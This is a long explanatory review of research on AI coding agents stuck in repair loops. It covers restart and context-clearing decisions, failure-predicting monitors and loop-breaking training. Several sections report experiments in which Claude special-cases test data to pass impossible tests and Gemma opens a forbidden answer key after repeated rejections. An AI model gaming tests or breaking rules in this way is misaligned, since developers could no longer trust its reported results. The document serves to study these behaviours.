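Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes tests of whether an internal state can change what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does after repeated failures. At each token, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in it that corresponds to a concept. Anthropic's researchers found directions for emotions such as "desperate" and "calm" by having the model process stories about characters with those emotions. They could then measure how active a direction was, or steer the model by pushing its activity along that direction.

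In one programming task, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. One test required the function to add 100,000 numbers in 0.0001 seconds, but Python's built-in sum function takes about 0.0005 seconds, so no honest solution could pass. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, and a simple formula gives the sum of such a list. Claude could therefore cheat by checking a few of the numbers and applying the formula, but the function would then give wrong answers for many other lists.

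The researchers tracked activity along the "desperate" direction during a run in which Claude cheated. It was low at first, rose after the first failed test, and kept rising with further failures. It was high when Claude considered the shortcut and dropped when the tests passed. This was a single run, and the pattern would look the same if desperation were only a by-product of failing and did not cause the cheating.

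The steering experiments are much stronger evidence. Across seven impossible tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it away from desperation and about 70% of the time when they steered it equally hard towards desperation. It cheated about 65% of the time when they suppressed calm and 10% when they increased it. On the list task, Claude cheated 30% of the time without steering, 100% with moderate steering towards desperation, and 0% with the opposite steering. The tasks and tests were the same throughout, so the representation of desperation can cause cheating.

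An agent can be in a state that makes it more likely to cheat while its text sounds composed. When the researchers increased desperation, Claude cheated more, but its reasoning showed no clear signs of emotion. Those signs did appear when they suppressed calm, including "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

The implications for fix loops are less clear. An agent that cheats successfully gets its tests to pass and stops making repairs, so cheating is a bad way out of the loop. The researchers measured how often Claude cheated, but not whether desperation made it keep a wrong diagnosis or skip a useful check. The evidence is more suggestive for spirals. In training transcripts, a "panicked" direction became active when an interface was stuck or data seemed contradictory. In one case, Claude searched for a username, found nobody and wrote "Oh no!" An easy test would be to steer an agent that has just read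 a harmless error, such as "connection refused", and see whether it starts to escalate.

### From rejection to rule-breaking

Steering might push a model's internal activity further than ordinary failures do. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tested whether rejection alone changes behavior. They gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement or quitting.

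Gemma misbehaved in 49% of cases after neutral replies and 65% after rejections. Nearly all the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. In one run, Gemma wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and then opened the key.

Rejection clearly caused the rule-breaking, but desperation may not have been involved. A model that has failed seven times has good evidence that its own methods don't work, which makes the answer key more useful to it whether or not it is desperate. In another test, rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors, which is some evidence against the idea that frustration makes a model reason badly in general.

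After adjusting for the number of rejections, the researchers found that internal measures of frustration and desperation predicted whether Gemma would break a rule, but the frustration score of its text did not. The odds of misbehavior were about 31% higher for each standard deviation increase in either internal measure.

However, when the researchers steered Gemma towards desperation, it misbehaved slightly less, and steering it in a random direction had almost the same effect. They used only small amounts of steering, so this is weak evidence that desperation plays no part. The internal measures may also have predicted misbehavior because they partly reflect how hopeless the task looks.

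Jhaveri and colleagues also retrained Gemma in several ways and had each version continue the same conversations, in which the original model had been rejected seven times. The calm and neutral narrations in the table below are Gemma's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, rewritten in a calm or neutral tone. The review examples show Gemma finding and fixing an error. Figures are percentage-point changes from the original model.

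| Training | Rule-breaking after rejections | Extra rule-breaking caused by rejection | Repairing a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with review examples | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral narration with review examples | −16.3 | +2.0 | about the same |
| Calm narration without review examples | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Training towards a joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
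| Documents that present failure as normal | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

Every trained version of Gemma broke fewer rules than the original model after reading the same text, so the training did more than make Gemma sound calmer. But the three versions trained on narrated solutions also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations. Their reaction to rejection had not clearly changed, and a calm tone in the training examples made no significant difference.

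Only the last two versions clearly reacted less to rejection, and they were also the worst at repairing errors. The joyful version noticed 24.5% of planted mistakes in complete solutions, compared with 40.5% for the original. If the same holds for agents, one that reacts too little to failure may be slower to notice that its diagnosis is wrong. These results come from one 2025 model, and the researchers trained each of the last two versions only once.

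### Answer thrashing

Sometimes a model sounds distressed while stuck between two answers, and the cause of the conflict is known. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report published with the model) describes a training transcript in which Claude had to find the area of a triangle. Claude repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48. It complained that it kept writing 48 by accident, said its fingers were possessed, and finally gave 48 as its answer.

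Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". It often happened when the training data listed the wrong answer to a problem. On the triangle problem, training had mistakenly rewarded Claude for answering 48. The researchers traced the 48 to a component of the model's internal activity that promoted this number and was already active while the model read the problem. Claude seems to have memorized 48 while its reasoning kept producing the other answer.

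The memorized answer explains the switching without panic, so the distressed language looks like a by-product here. Another component representing panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that this component was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. The researchers don't report switching it off, so panic may still have made it harder for Claude to settle on 24.

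Anthropic also covers answer thrashing in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary, *Answer Thrashing*, the behavior occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. Averaged over 40 examples, internal measures of emotions such as stubbornness and outrage jumped when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it switched back and forth, and returned to normal when it recovered. If the jump came only with the first wrong answer, these emotions can't have caused that answer, but they could have helped prolong the switching.

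Answer thrashing resembles the oscillation between two patches described earlier, but in most cases it probably has a different cause. An agent that alternates between patches usually doesn't know which one is right, whereas Claude had worked out the correct area several times. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

### Is the model continuing a story?

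A simpler explanation for much of this language may be that the model is continuing a context that reads like the story of a breakdown. After several despairing messages, another one is likely, just as another wrong sum is likely after a list of wrong sums.

The Anthropic researchers' findings partly support this view. The emotion directions they found are active for any character in a text, including the user and people in fiction. These directions also mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. A steady tone of despair could therefore come from the model rereading its earlier despairing text at every step.

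The clearest example is Soligo and colleagues' retrained Gemma, which almost never became highly frustrated in ordinary tests. But when the researchers had it continue a reply that was already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher. The retraining usually kept Gemma from becoming distressed, but often failed to stop distress that was already in the text. Changing the subject may stop it. In Jhaveri and colleagues' tests, the original Gemma's frustration score fell to almost zero when the next message was an unrelated question about a refrigerator, even though the earlier text was still in its context.

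Even if this explanation is right, the language could do harm. Desperate characters often take drastic action, so a model that continues such a story might delete its files or report a crime. The despairing text would then help cause those actions, much as earlier mistakes help cause later ones in self-conditioning. The text would be a mere by-product only if the agent would take the same actions whatever the text's tone.

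The useful question is whether the distress arises from the emotional wording in the context or from the plain record of failures. Asking whether it comes from the text or from inside the model doesn't help, because the model has to rebuild any internal state from the context at each step.

Researchers could test whether distress helps keep agents stuck by stopping stuck agents and letting each continue from two versions of its history. Both versions would contain the same actions, observations, beliefs and plans, but one would keep the agent's distressed wording and the other would use neutral wording. If the agents made more useful checks and fewer repeated repairs with the neutral version, the distressed wording had helped keep them stuck. If the wording made no difference, the researchers could leave the text unchanged and reduce the model's internal activity for desperation to the level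 of a fresh agent. An improvement would show that the model's internal response to failure had helped keep the agents stuck.

Existing results hint that tone matters less than internal activity. Steering made Claude cheat without sounding upset, and Gemma's tone didn't predict its rule-breaking. But both results concern misconduct, not repeated repairs. The rewritten histories would also have to keep every belief unchanged, because despairing messages often contain factual claims. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in Vending-Bench that its business was dead, that false belief gave it a reason to stop selling, which a calmer tone wouldn't have removed.

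## When to continue, restart or clear the context

By the time an agent is stuck, its context may be full of failed commands, wrong explanations and sometimes despairing comments, and the agent has usually changed some files too. A developer can let the run continue, give the agent a clean restart, or clear the conversation and keep the edited files.

Suppose the agent with the failing price test has made its five patches for a slow server. If it continues, the patches are still in the code and its context still has a record of them. After a clean restart, the code returns to its original state and the context contains only the developer's request, so the agent has to explore the project again. If the harness clears only the conversation, the agent finds a test that waits ten seconds and retries five times, with no record that these changes were failed guesses. It might take them as evidence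 that the server is slow.

### Opposing advice from practitioners

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends clearing the conversation after two failed corrections, because by then the context is cluttered with failed approaches. It advises the user to start again with a more specific prompt that includes what they have learned. According to the guide, starting again this way "almost always outperforms" a long session full of corrections, but Anthropic gives no figures.

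Ji, by contrast, recommends leaving failed actions in the context and warns against resetting the model's state in the hope that random variation will produce a better attempt.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to because they address different situations. Anthropic's is for a person who is watching the agent and knows something the agent doesn't. For example, a developer might write in the new prompt that someone changed the server's settings last week. The new session then has better information as well as less clutter, and the information alone might explain the improvement. Ji's is for an agent in the middle of a task, with nobody there to write a better prompt. Its failed actions may be the only new information it has. Chen and colleagues found that deleting them can make the agent repeat the same action.

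A restart can also reset less than the user intended. Claude Code's command for clearing the conversation resets only the context. The separate /rewind command can restore the conversation, the files or both to an earlier point, but it tracks only changes Claude made with its file-editing tools. If the agent rewrote the shop's startup script with a shell command, /rewind won't undo that change.

### A model of repeated attempts

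Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a mathematical argument for clearing the context. In Yang's model, an agent's first attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*₀. If it fails, the failed attempt stays in the context and "contaminates" it, so that each later attempt has a lower probability of success, *p*₁. The probability that the agent succeeds within *K* attempts is

*P* = *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

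The first term is the chance of success on the first attempt. The second is the chance that the first attempt fails, multiplied by the chance that at least one of the remaining *K* − 1 attempts succeeds.

Yang applies the formula to figures from Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent. Verdent reported that its agent resolved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. With *p*₀ = 0.761, *p*₁ = 0.113 and *K* = 3, the formula gives 0.761 + 0.239 × (1 − 0.887²) = 0.812. If every attempt independently had a 76.1% chance of success, the result would be 1 − 0.239³ = 0.986. Yang attributes the difference of 17 percentage points to contamination and concludes that clearing the context before a retry is always beneficial.

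The exact match with Verdent's 81.2% is not evidence for the model, because Yang calculated *p*₁ from that figure. The results fit just as well if a failed attempt has no effect on the next one. For example, if the agent can never solve 18.8% of the tasks and has a 93.7% chance on each attempt at the others, it will resolve 76.1% of all tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three.

This effect of difficulty can be large, as Yang's own comparison data show. Another coding agent, USEagent, resolved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five, although every attempt started afresh. If each attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of resolving any task, five attempts would have resolved 86.7%. Fitting Yang's formula to USEagent's results gives a *p*₁ of about 0.07, which would suggest severe contamination between runs that shared no context. Yang recognizes that some tasks are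 harder and that the model leaves this out. But without a test in which Verdent's agent retries the same tasks with a cleared context, there is no way to tell how much of its shortfall is also due to task difficulty.

The paper's results on how many extra attempts contamination makes necessary are also unreliable. They rest on the claim that log(1/(1 − *p*₁)) is greater than log(1/(1 − *p*₀)), but the reverse is true whenever *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₀. With the figures above, the two values are 0.12 and 1.43. The success formula doesn't depend on this claim and is correct if its assumptions hold, but it favors a cleared context only because Yang assumes that *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀.

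### Whether a fresh attempt would do better

In Yang's formula, the agent finishes each attempt before it starts the next. Deciding whether to restart is harder during a run, because a fresh attempt gets only the remaining time or money. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, argue that a developer should restart only if a fresh attempt on the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than the current run. A run that will probably fail may still be worth continuing, since a fresh attempt may be even less likely to succeed.

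Suppose an agent has a budget of 30 model calls and hasn't solved its task after 16. If this kind of agent finishes within ten calls 60% of the time and otherwise never finishes, the current run will never finish. A fresh attempt has a 60% chance of success in the remaining 14 calls, so the developer should restart. But if the agent always finishes at call 20, the current run is four calls from success and a fresh attempt would run out of budget, so the developer should let the current run continue.

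In both cases, the developer has seen 16 calls without success. To choose correctly, the developer needs to know how long this agent usually takes on such tasks or find evidence in the run that distinguishes the two cases.

Jain and Vedam found real models that differ in this way. They had GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attempt seven issues from the SymPy algebra library five times, with up to 30 calls per attempt. Luna solved most of its tasks early, while DeepSeek often needed 20 calls or more. When Jain and Vedam used the recorded runs to simulate a restart after 16 calls, Luna's success rate rose from 82.9% to 85.1%, but DeepSeek's fell from 68.6% to 26.3%.

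Even Luna's small gain came from a single failed run on one task, and it did not carry over to 12 new tasks. Luna solved seven of them within 15 calls every time, so it never reached the restart at call 16. On the other five, which were much harder, it succeeded only once in 25 attempts, at call 23, and a restart would have prevented that success.

A program that predicts failure can't settle the question by itself. Let *q* be the share of runs that would succeed if they continued, and *p* the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds on the remaining budget. A monitor flags a share τ of the runs that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed, and the harness restarts every flagged run. Jain and Vedam show that the success rate changes by

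*G* = (1 − *q*)τ*p* − *q*φ(1 − *p*)

The first term counts the failing runs that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts the good runs that it turns into failures. Suppose half of all runs would succeed without a restart, and a 90% accurate monitor flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the good ones. Restarting the flagged runs raises the overall success rate by 35 percentage points if fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, but lowers it by 5 points if they never succeed. In the DeepSeek runs, restarting at call 16 would have gained nothing even with a perfect monitor, because no attempt at the tasks in question had ever finished within 14 calls.

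The decision is much easier when the run has already ended, because restarting can't give up a chance of success. In a later test with a budget of 60 calls, most of Luna's runs on four hard tasks ended early because the model had written three invalid tool calls in a row. In a simulation, using the leftover calls for a new attempt raised the success rate from 5% to 9%.

### Early signs of failure

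In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model to monitor a coding agent and predict whether its run would fail, based on the issue and the last eight steps. They tested it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each task five times. For agents using Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor caught 68% of the runs that would have failed when it was allowed to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

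Giving the flagged runs a clean restart raised the resolve rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, even though each new attempt had a full budget.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a monitor can predict most failures without being able to tell when a restart would help. An agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task, so the monitor can predict most failures just by identifying hard tasks. A fresh attempt at a hard task is likely to fail too, so to decide on a restart, the monitor has to detect that this run is going worse than other attempts at the same task.

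Srinivasan and colleagues used 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness to test whether monitors can do this. They paired successful and failed runs on the same task and measured how often a predictor scored the successful run higher. A random guess would be right 50% of the time.

After the first 20,000 tokens of a run, no method they tried did noticeably better than that. One method counted events such as repeated commands, error messages, edits and tests. Another was a small language model adapted from Wang and colleagues' monitor, which scored 50% over 32,406 runs. By then, 88% of the runs in the largest collection had already included a test and 33% had included an edit.

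The predictors improved slightly later in the runs. In the same collection, the event counts scored 54% after 40,000 tokens and 56% after 60,000, but only 23% of the runs were still going by 60,000 tokens. Ranking runs only by how often other attempts at the same task had succeeded would score 97% when comparing runs on different tasks, but would be no better than guessing between two runs on the same task. A monitor tested only on mixed tasks can therefore seem far more useful than it is.

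Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated restarts. They stopped some runs at 20,000 tokens, replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task, and gave the two attempts a combined limit of between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens. They tried 224 combinations of agent, token limit, share of runs stopped, and whether the runs to stop were chosen by a predictor or at random. In 216 of them, continuing either resolved more tasks without using more tokens or resolved as many tasks with fewer tokens. Seven of the other eight were ties, and in the last, restarting resolved slightly more tasks but used more tokens.

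In one typical comparison, SWE-agent with a Qwen3.5 model had a budget of 75,000 tokens. It resolved 28.7% of tasks when it continued and 20.7% when the harness restarted the lowest-scoring half of the runs. Restarting also used slightly more tokens. Each new attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to use some of them to explore the code again.

The 216 wins somewhat overstate the case for continuing, because half of the comparisons had budgets of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. With these budgets, a restart left so few tokens that at least 91% of runs could not have finished. But continuing also won 111 of the 112 comparisons with larger budgets.

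These results apply to restarts at one fixed point, with fairly simple predictors and open-weight models. A score of 50% is also an average over all kinds of runs, so it doesn't rule out rare but unmistakable signs, such as fifty identical commands in a row.

A harness can also stop a run to save money, without starting a new one. Wang and colleagues' monitor, at its most cautious setting, stopped 13% of the Qwen3.6-27B runs and saved 20% of all tokens. About a quarter of the stopped runs would have succeeded, so the agent resolved roughly three fewer issues per 100 runs. Srinivasan and colleagues object that if a monitor mainly detects hard tasks, a developer could screen those out beforehand and also save the tokens spent before the alarm.

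### Restart points chosen with hindsight

Some runs contain points where a restart is clearly better, although the monitors couldn't detect them. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for these points in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs by an agent using Qwen3.6-27B, reconstructed the files and context at many steps in each run, and let the agent continue repeatedly from each step, with an average of 331 continuations per run. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the run's chance of success at that step.

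They then applied the same rule as Jain and Vedam, with a margin for error. A restart point was the first step at which a fresh attempt with the remaining budget was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Of the 47 runs, 30 had a restart point, on average at step 7 of a 100-step budget. When they started eight fresh attempts for each, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

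This is good evidence that such points exist, but no harness could have found them the same way, because the researchers already knew that all 47 runs had failed and used the benchmark's hidden tests to locate the points. The 26% may be slightly too low if it comes from the same measurements that the researchers used to select the points. The runs came from only 21 of 150 tasks, the ones the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. Of the other tasks, the agent had solved 77 every time and 28 never, and a restart makes little difference on such tasks.

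More practical ways of choosing the restart point would have lowered the expected success rate. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to read each failed run and mark the first mistake. Restarting there would have lowered the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models also found mistakes in runs that had succeeded. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the rate by 7 points.

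The measurements also help explain why early monitors fail. In 35 of the 47 runs, the step with the largest drop in the chance of success came no later than the agent's first edit. In 81% of cases, the agent was only reading at that step. In one run on Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 turned the agent's attention to the wrong class, and the share of successful continuations fell from 9 in 32 to none. A monitor would have recorded a codebase search, which successful agents do all the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually, with no single decisive step.

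A run can therefore become very unlikely to succeed well before it shows any sign of a fix loop. By the time the agent starts making repeated patches, less of the budget is left for a restart.

### Keeping the edits but dropping the conversation

Wang and colleagues got much better results when the new attempt had access to the old attempt's edits. After an alarm, the harness restores the original code and starts a new conversation, but also offers the agent a patch containing the earlier edits. The patch is not applied at first, and the instructions describe it as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt. The agent can inspect, apply or ignore it. The table shows the results at the same setting as before.

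| Agent's model | Resolve rate without restarts | With clean restarts | With the old edits on offer | Extra tokens, clean restarts | Extra tokens, old edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% | 12% | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 18% | 44% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 10% | 37% |

The published rates for Qwen3.6-27B suggest that the old edits helped more by limiting the harm from the monitor's false alarms than by giving failing agents a head start. Out of every 100 runs, the monitor stopped about 39, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Clean restarts turned about 4.6 of the 23 failures into successes and about 4.4 of the 16 successes into failures, so the two effects nearly canceled out. When the restarted agents were offered the old edits, those figures were about 6.6 and 1.4. This method therefore beat clean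 restarts by five percentage points, three of which came from losing fewer of the runs that would have succeeded without a restart.

After an alarm, the harness also let the run continue until the agent had made its next edit and then gone five steps without another, so that the patch would be complete. When Wang and colleagues stopped runs at the alarm instead, new attempts ruined 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs, compared with 8.8% with the wait. Part of the success comes from letting the old run continue a little longer, which also adds to the higher cost.

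Wang and colleagues chose to give the new agent the edits from the first attempt because they had noticed that long written summaries of that attempt led new agents into the same faulty reasoning, though they give no figures. Edits can also carry a wrong diagnosis. In the price test, a new agent could tell from the patches that someone had blamed a slow server. It probably matters that the patch is optional and comes with a warning.

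Jain and Vedam tested a version in which the agent had no such choice. When Luna wrote three invalid tool calls in a row, the harness deleted the conversation, left the files as they were, and gave a new copy of the agent the original issue and a short list of the changed files. They used the four hard tasks on which most of Luna's runs had ended early. With the reset, agents succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost was 57% higher.

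The intervention fixed the problem that triggered it. Without it, 18 of the 20 runs ended in invalid tool calls, and with it none did. The agents kept working until the budget ran out but still didn't solve the tasks, so counting only crashed runs would make the intervention look much more successful than it was.

This counts against the idea that a cluttered conversation was the main reason these agents failed, but it doesn't show that clearing the conversation is useless. Luna had succeeded only once in 40 earlier attempts at these tasks, so the tasks may have been too hard for any treatment to help much, and wrong edits in the files may have held the new agents back.

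In a follow-up on the same four tasks, Jain and Vedam gave an agent the original code and all the failed patches, labeled as failed hypotheses. The agent wrote a new patch for each task, but none passed. This was a hard test, because each attempt had only 12 calls and earlier fresh attempts at these tasks hadn't succeeded that quickly either.

### When the new attempt repeats the old mistake

A restart can also fail because the agent repeats its mistake. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) studied this with puzzle games that agents play by clicking on the screen. In one, Bolt Unscrew, the player removes boards by moving their screws into free holes. A player who fills the last hole without releasing a board has no moves left, but the game doesn't indicate that the level is lost.

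The researchers placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 such dead ends, and without a hint it recovered from only 8. In two thirds of the runs, it blamed the rejected moves on clicking errors and tried other targets, much as an agent in a fix loop tries one patch after another. When the researchers truthfully told the agent that the board needed recovery, it recovered in 23 of 24 cases, and it never restarted a board that was still solvable. Current agents can therefore readily restart when they have reliable information about their situation.

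However, agents did not complete the level in any of 126 retries from the restarted board. Zhang and colleagues ran these retries under three conditions: with the earlier attempt cleared from the context, with its full history, or with a summary the agent had written. In the main set of 72 retries, 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before, and agents with the full history returned there at least as often as those without it.

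The summaries help explain why memory was no use. In all 24, the agent attributed the failure to clicking errors or missing observations and never mentioned that the free holes had run out. In 15 of them, it advised its successor to resume the failed attempt. The agents knew what they had done but not why it had failed, so they had no reason to change their plan on the next attempt. Clearing the context didn't help either, because even without any memory of the first attempt, the agent chose moves in the same way and got stuck at the same point.

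No retry succeeded under any condition, so the experiment can't show which kind of memory is best. It also can't show whether a correct explanation would have helped, because none of the summaries contained one. In a separate test across all six games, giving Sol a card with the rules raised the share of levels it completed from 50% to 60%. This suggests that accurate information helps, but an agent can know the rules and still plan badly.

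Repeated restarts occasionally work. On a later Bolt Unscrew level, GPT-6 Astra, which in this case could also write and run code, got stuck without removing any boards in each of its first five attempts, then cleared the level on its eighth. A harness set to stop after five identical failures would have ended the run before then. A human player initially made the same mistake as Astra and needed three attempts.

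## Training and tools that break loops

Restarting a stuck agent often does more harm than good, so developers also try to get it unstuck within the same run, or train the model to get stuck less often. Most of these remedies respond to repeated tool calls. They can end the repetition without solving the task, and they may not affect an agent that varies its actions but keeps the same wrong belief.

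### Interventions during a run

Chen and colleagues' DeLoop paper tested several simple interventions on Qwen3-8B as it worked on 300 CodeGym puzzles in a harness that compressed its history. One intervention blocked any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. The others were used only when a detector flagged the agent as stuck. The harness then prompted the model to criticize its own behavior, sent it a reminder, or ended the run.

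| Intervention | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Self-criticism when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Run ended when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |

The 46.7% loop rate with the blocker includes calls that the blocker refused. The rate was 5.7% when counting only calls that ran. But the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker (69.8%). The agent wrote out every refused call in full, so the blocker saved no tokens. The agent also solved no more tasks than it did without the blocker.

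The loop rate is a poor measure of the other interventions. A run counts as looping after a single repeat, and the detector presumably can't trigger until at least one has occurred. These interventions therefore come too late to lower the rate, even if they end the loop at once. The other columns are more informative, but they don't show a benefit either.

A blocker like this could interfere with software repair. If the agent with the price test corrects the port and reruns the test, the blocker would return the old "connection refused", and the agent would conclude that the right fix had failed. In Chen and colleagues' runs without a blocker, about 30% of repeated calls returned a new result. A safer blocker would clear its record of earlier calls whenever the agent changes a file.

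A reminder worked better in a genomics agent, but the instruction was easier to follow. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes DNA data in 16 fixed steps, using an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The model often failed to recognize that it had finished a step and kept repeating a call. When the harness detected this, it sent the model a reminder to stop using tools and write its report. This ended 12 of 14 loops, but four of those 12 steps still failed. The reminder ended the loop by ending the step, so it probably helped mainly where the work was already done.

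Hints can also target more specific behavior. ToolPulse, the monitor described in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, looks for identical calls, recurring sequences, repeated errors with no change in between, and edits to files the agent has never opened. When it finds one, it adds a hint to what the agent reads next. The researchers compared four kinds of hint with no hint in 1,350 runs of SWE-agent on 90 bugs. A separate model judged that agents substantively changed course after 61.6% to 90.9% of the justified alerts about longer patterns. But the number of correct patches barely changed, with 101 of 270 runs passing the tests without hints and 99 to 105 of 270 passing in each condition with them.

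The response rates may overstate the hints' effect, because the researchers don't report how often agents changed course at similar points without a hint. In a small pilot, one model without hints issued the same call twice in a row three times, and each time it stopped repeating the call on its own. After alerts about three identical calls, agents switched to another action in 80 of 164 cases, but in 60 of those 80 they repeated a call again later in the run.

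The simplest hint, which only named the behavior, got the best overall response. Advice from a second model did worse. Hints can also interrupt a sensible repair. In one pilot task, the agent without hints installed a missing testing program, while the agent with hints first tried to write replacement code and returned to installing the program only after more failures.

To end a fix loop, a hint has to address the diagnosed cause. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, a system that produces such hints after a run has failed. PROBE collects the run's errors, tool calls and test results, and a second model uses them to write a diagnosis. Fixed rules then block any advice that the evidence doesn't support or the agent can't act on. The advice has to specify what to look at, what to do, how to check the result and when to stop.

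One of PROBE's cases closely resembles the price test. A web service's sign-up page couldn't reach another part of the system because a configuration file contained the wrong port. The agent submitted its work without checking the connection. PROBE's advice was to compare the port in the file with the one in use, correct it, repeat the sign-up request, and submit only once it worked. Similar advice could have ended the fix loop in the price test.

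PROBE also helped agents solve more tasks. Of 257 tasks they had failed, agents solved 56 (21.8%) on one further attempt with PROBE's advice, compared with 24 with an ordinary summary of the failed run and 6 with only the evaluator's feedback. However, PROBE was used only on runs known to have failed and could draw on the evaluator's findings, information that an agent in ordinary use often lacks.

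The engineers who reviewed the failures classified only 26 of the 257 runs as mainly retry loops, and 5 of those recovered. They attributed 83 failures to the agent not checking its work properly. PROBE identified the type of failure correctly in 168 runs, but only a third as many recovered. Some runs also recovered without a correct identification. Among 35 runs that broke down around the final submission, PROBE was right about only 12 but 15 recovered, so at least 3 did so despite a wrong identification.

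### Training on the agent's own loops

An agent with a blocker keeps trying to repeat itself, so Chen and colleagues changed the model instead. Their method, DeLoop, takes its training examples from the agent's own runs:

1. The agent works on training tasks with a compressed history, and a program flags every call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same result.
2. The repeated call becomes the rejected example. In the server puzzle described earlier, this is the search that returned "3,0" again.
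3. The first later action that isn't a repeat, and isn't the same call, becomes the preferred example. In the puzzle, the agent eventually marked the server as visited. If the agent never breaks the loop, the method discards the case.
4. The method pairs both examples with the same history, which is the text the agent had read just before the repeated call.
5. Training then makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one.

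Nobody has to label the runs or know the right answers, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a standard training method. Let *x* be the history, *y*⁺ the preferred action and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and π₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. Training minimizes the loss

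*L* = −ln σ(*β* [ln(π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − ln(π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*))])

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. At the start, the model being trained is identical to the original, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the preferred action's probability and divides the rejected action's probability by 100, the loss falls to about 0.57.

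The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even if the preferred action becomes less likely. Here, the average log probability of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the repeated call fell much further, from −40.6 to −132.6. The model mainly learned not to repeat the call, rather than what to do instead.

On Qwen3-8B, DeLoop reduced the loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7. Success hardly changed, rising from 25.1% to 25.9%, so this model seems to have been looping mostly on puzzles it couldn't solve anyway. On Qwen3-32B, the loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Compression had lowered the larger model's success rate by nine points, and the training recovered most of that loss.

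Chen and colleagues also tried penalizing repeats. The model generated new runs during training and lost reward for every repeated call. This lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 15.0% and left success at 24.7%. A penalty only discourages repeats, whereas DeLoop also teaches the model what to do instead. The choice of alternative matters, since the loop rate was 41.9% when the researchers replaced the preferred actions with random ones from the same history. When they trained the model only to imitate the preferred actions, the loop rate was 37.7%.

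DeLoop reduces repetition partly by making the agent finish sooner. At 250 points where the agent had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% before training. On the puzzles where this led to very short runs, the trained and untrained models both succeeded 30.1% of the time, but the trained model took 2.7 steps and the untrained one took 13.0. The trained model also repeated itself less often at any given point in a run, so shorter runs don't explain the whole reduction.

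The loop rate alone can be a misleading measure of whether the training worked. With a higher learning rate, the agent largely avoided loops by giving up. Its loop rate fell to 0.7%, but it took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3%.

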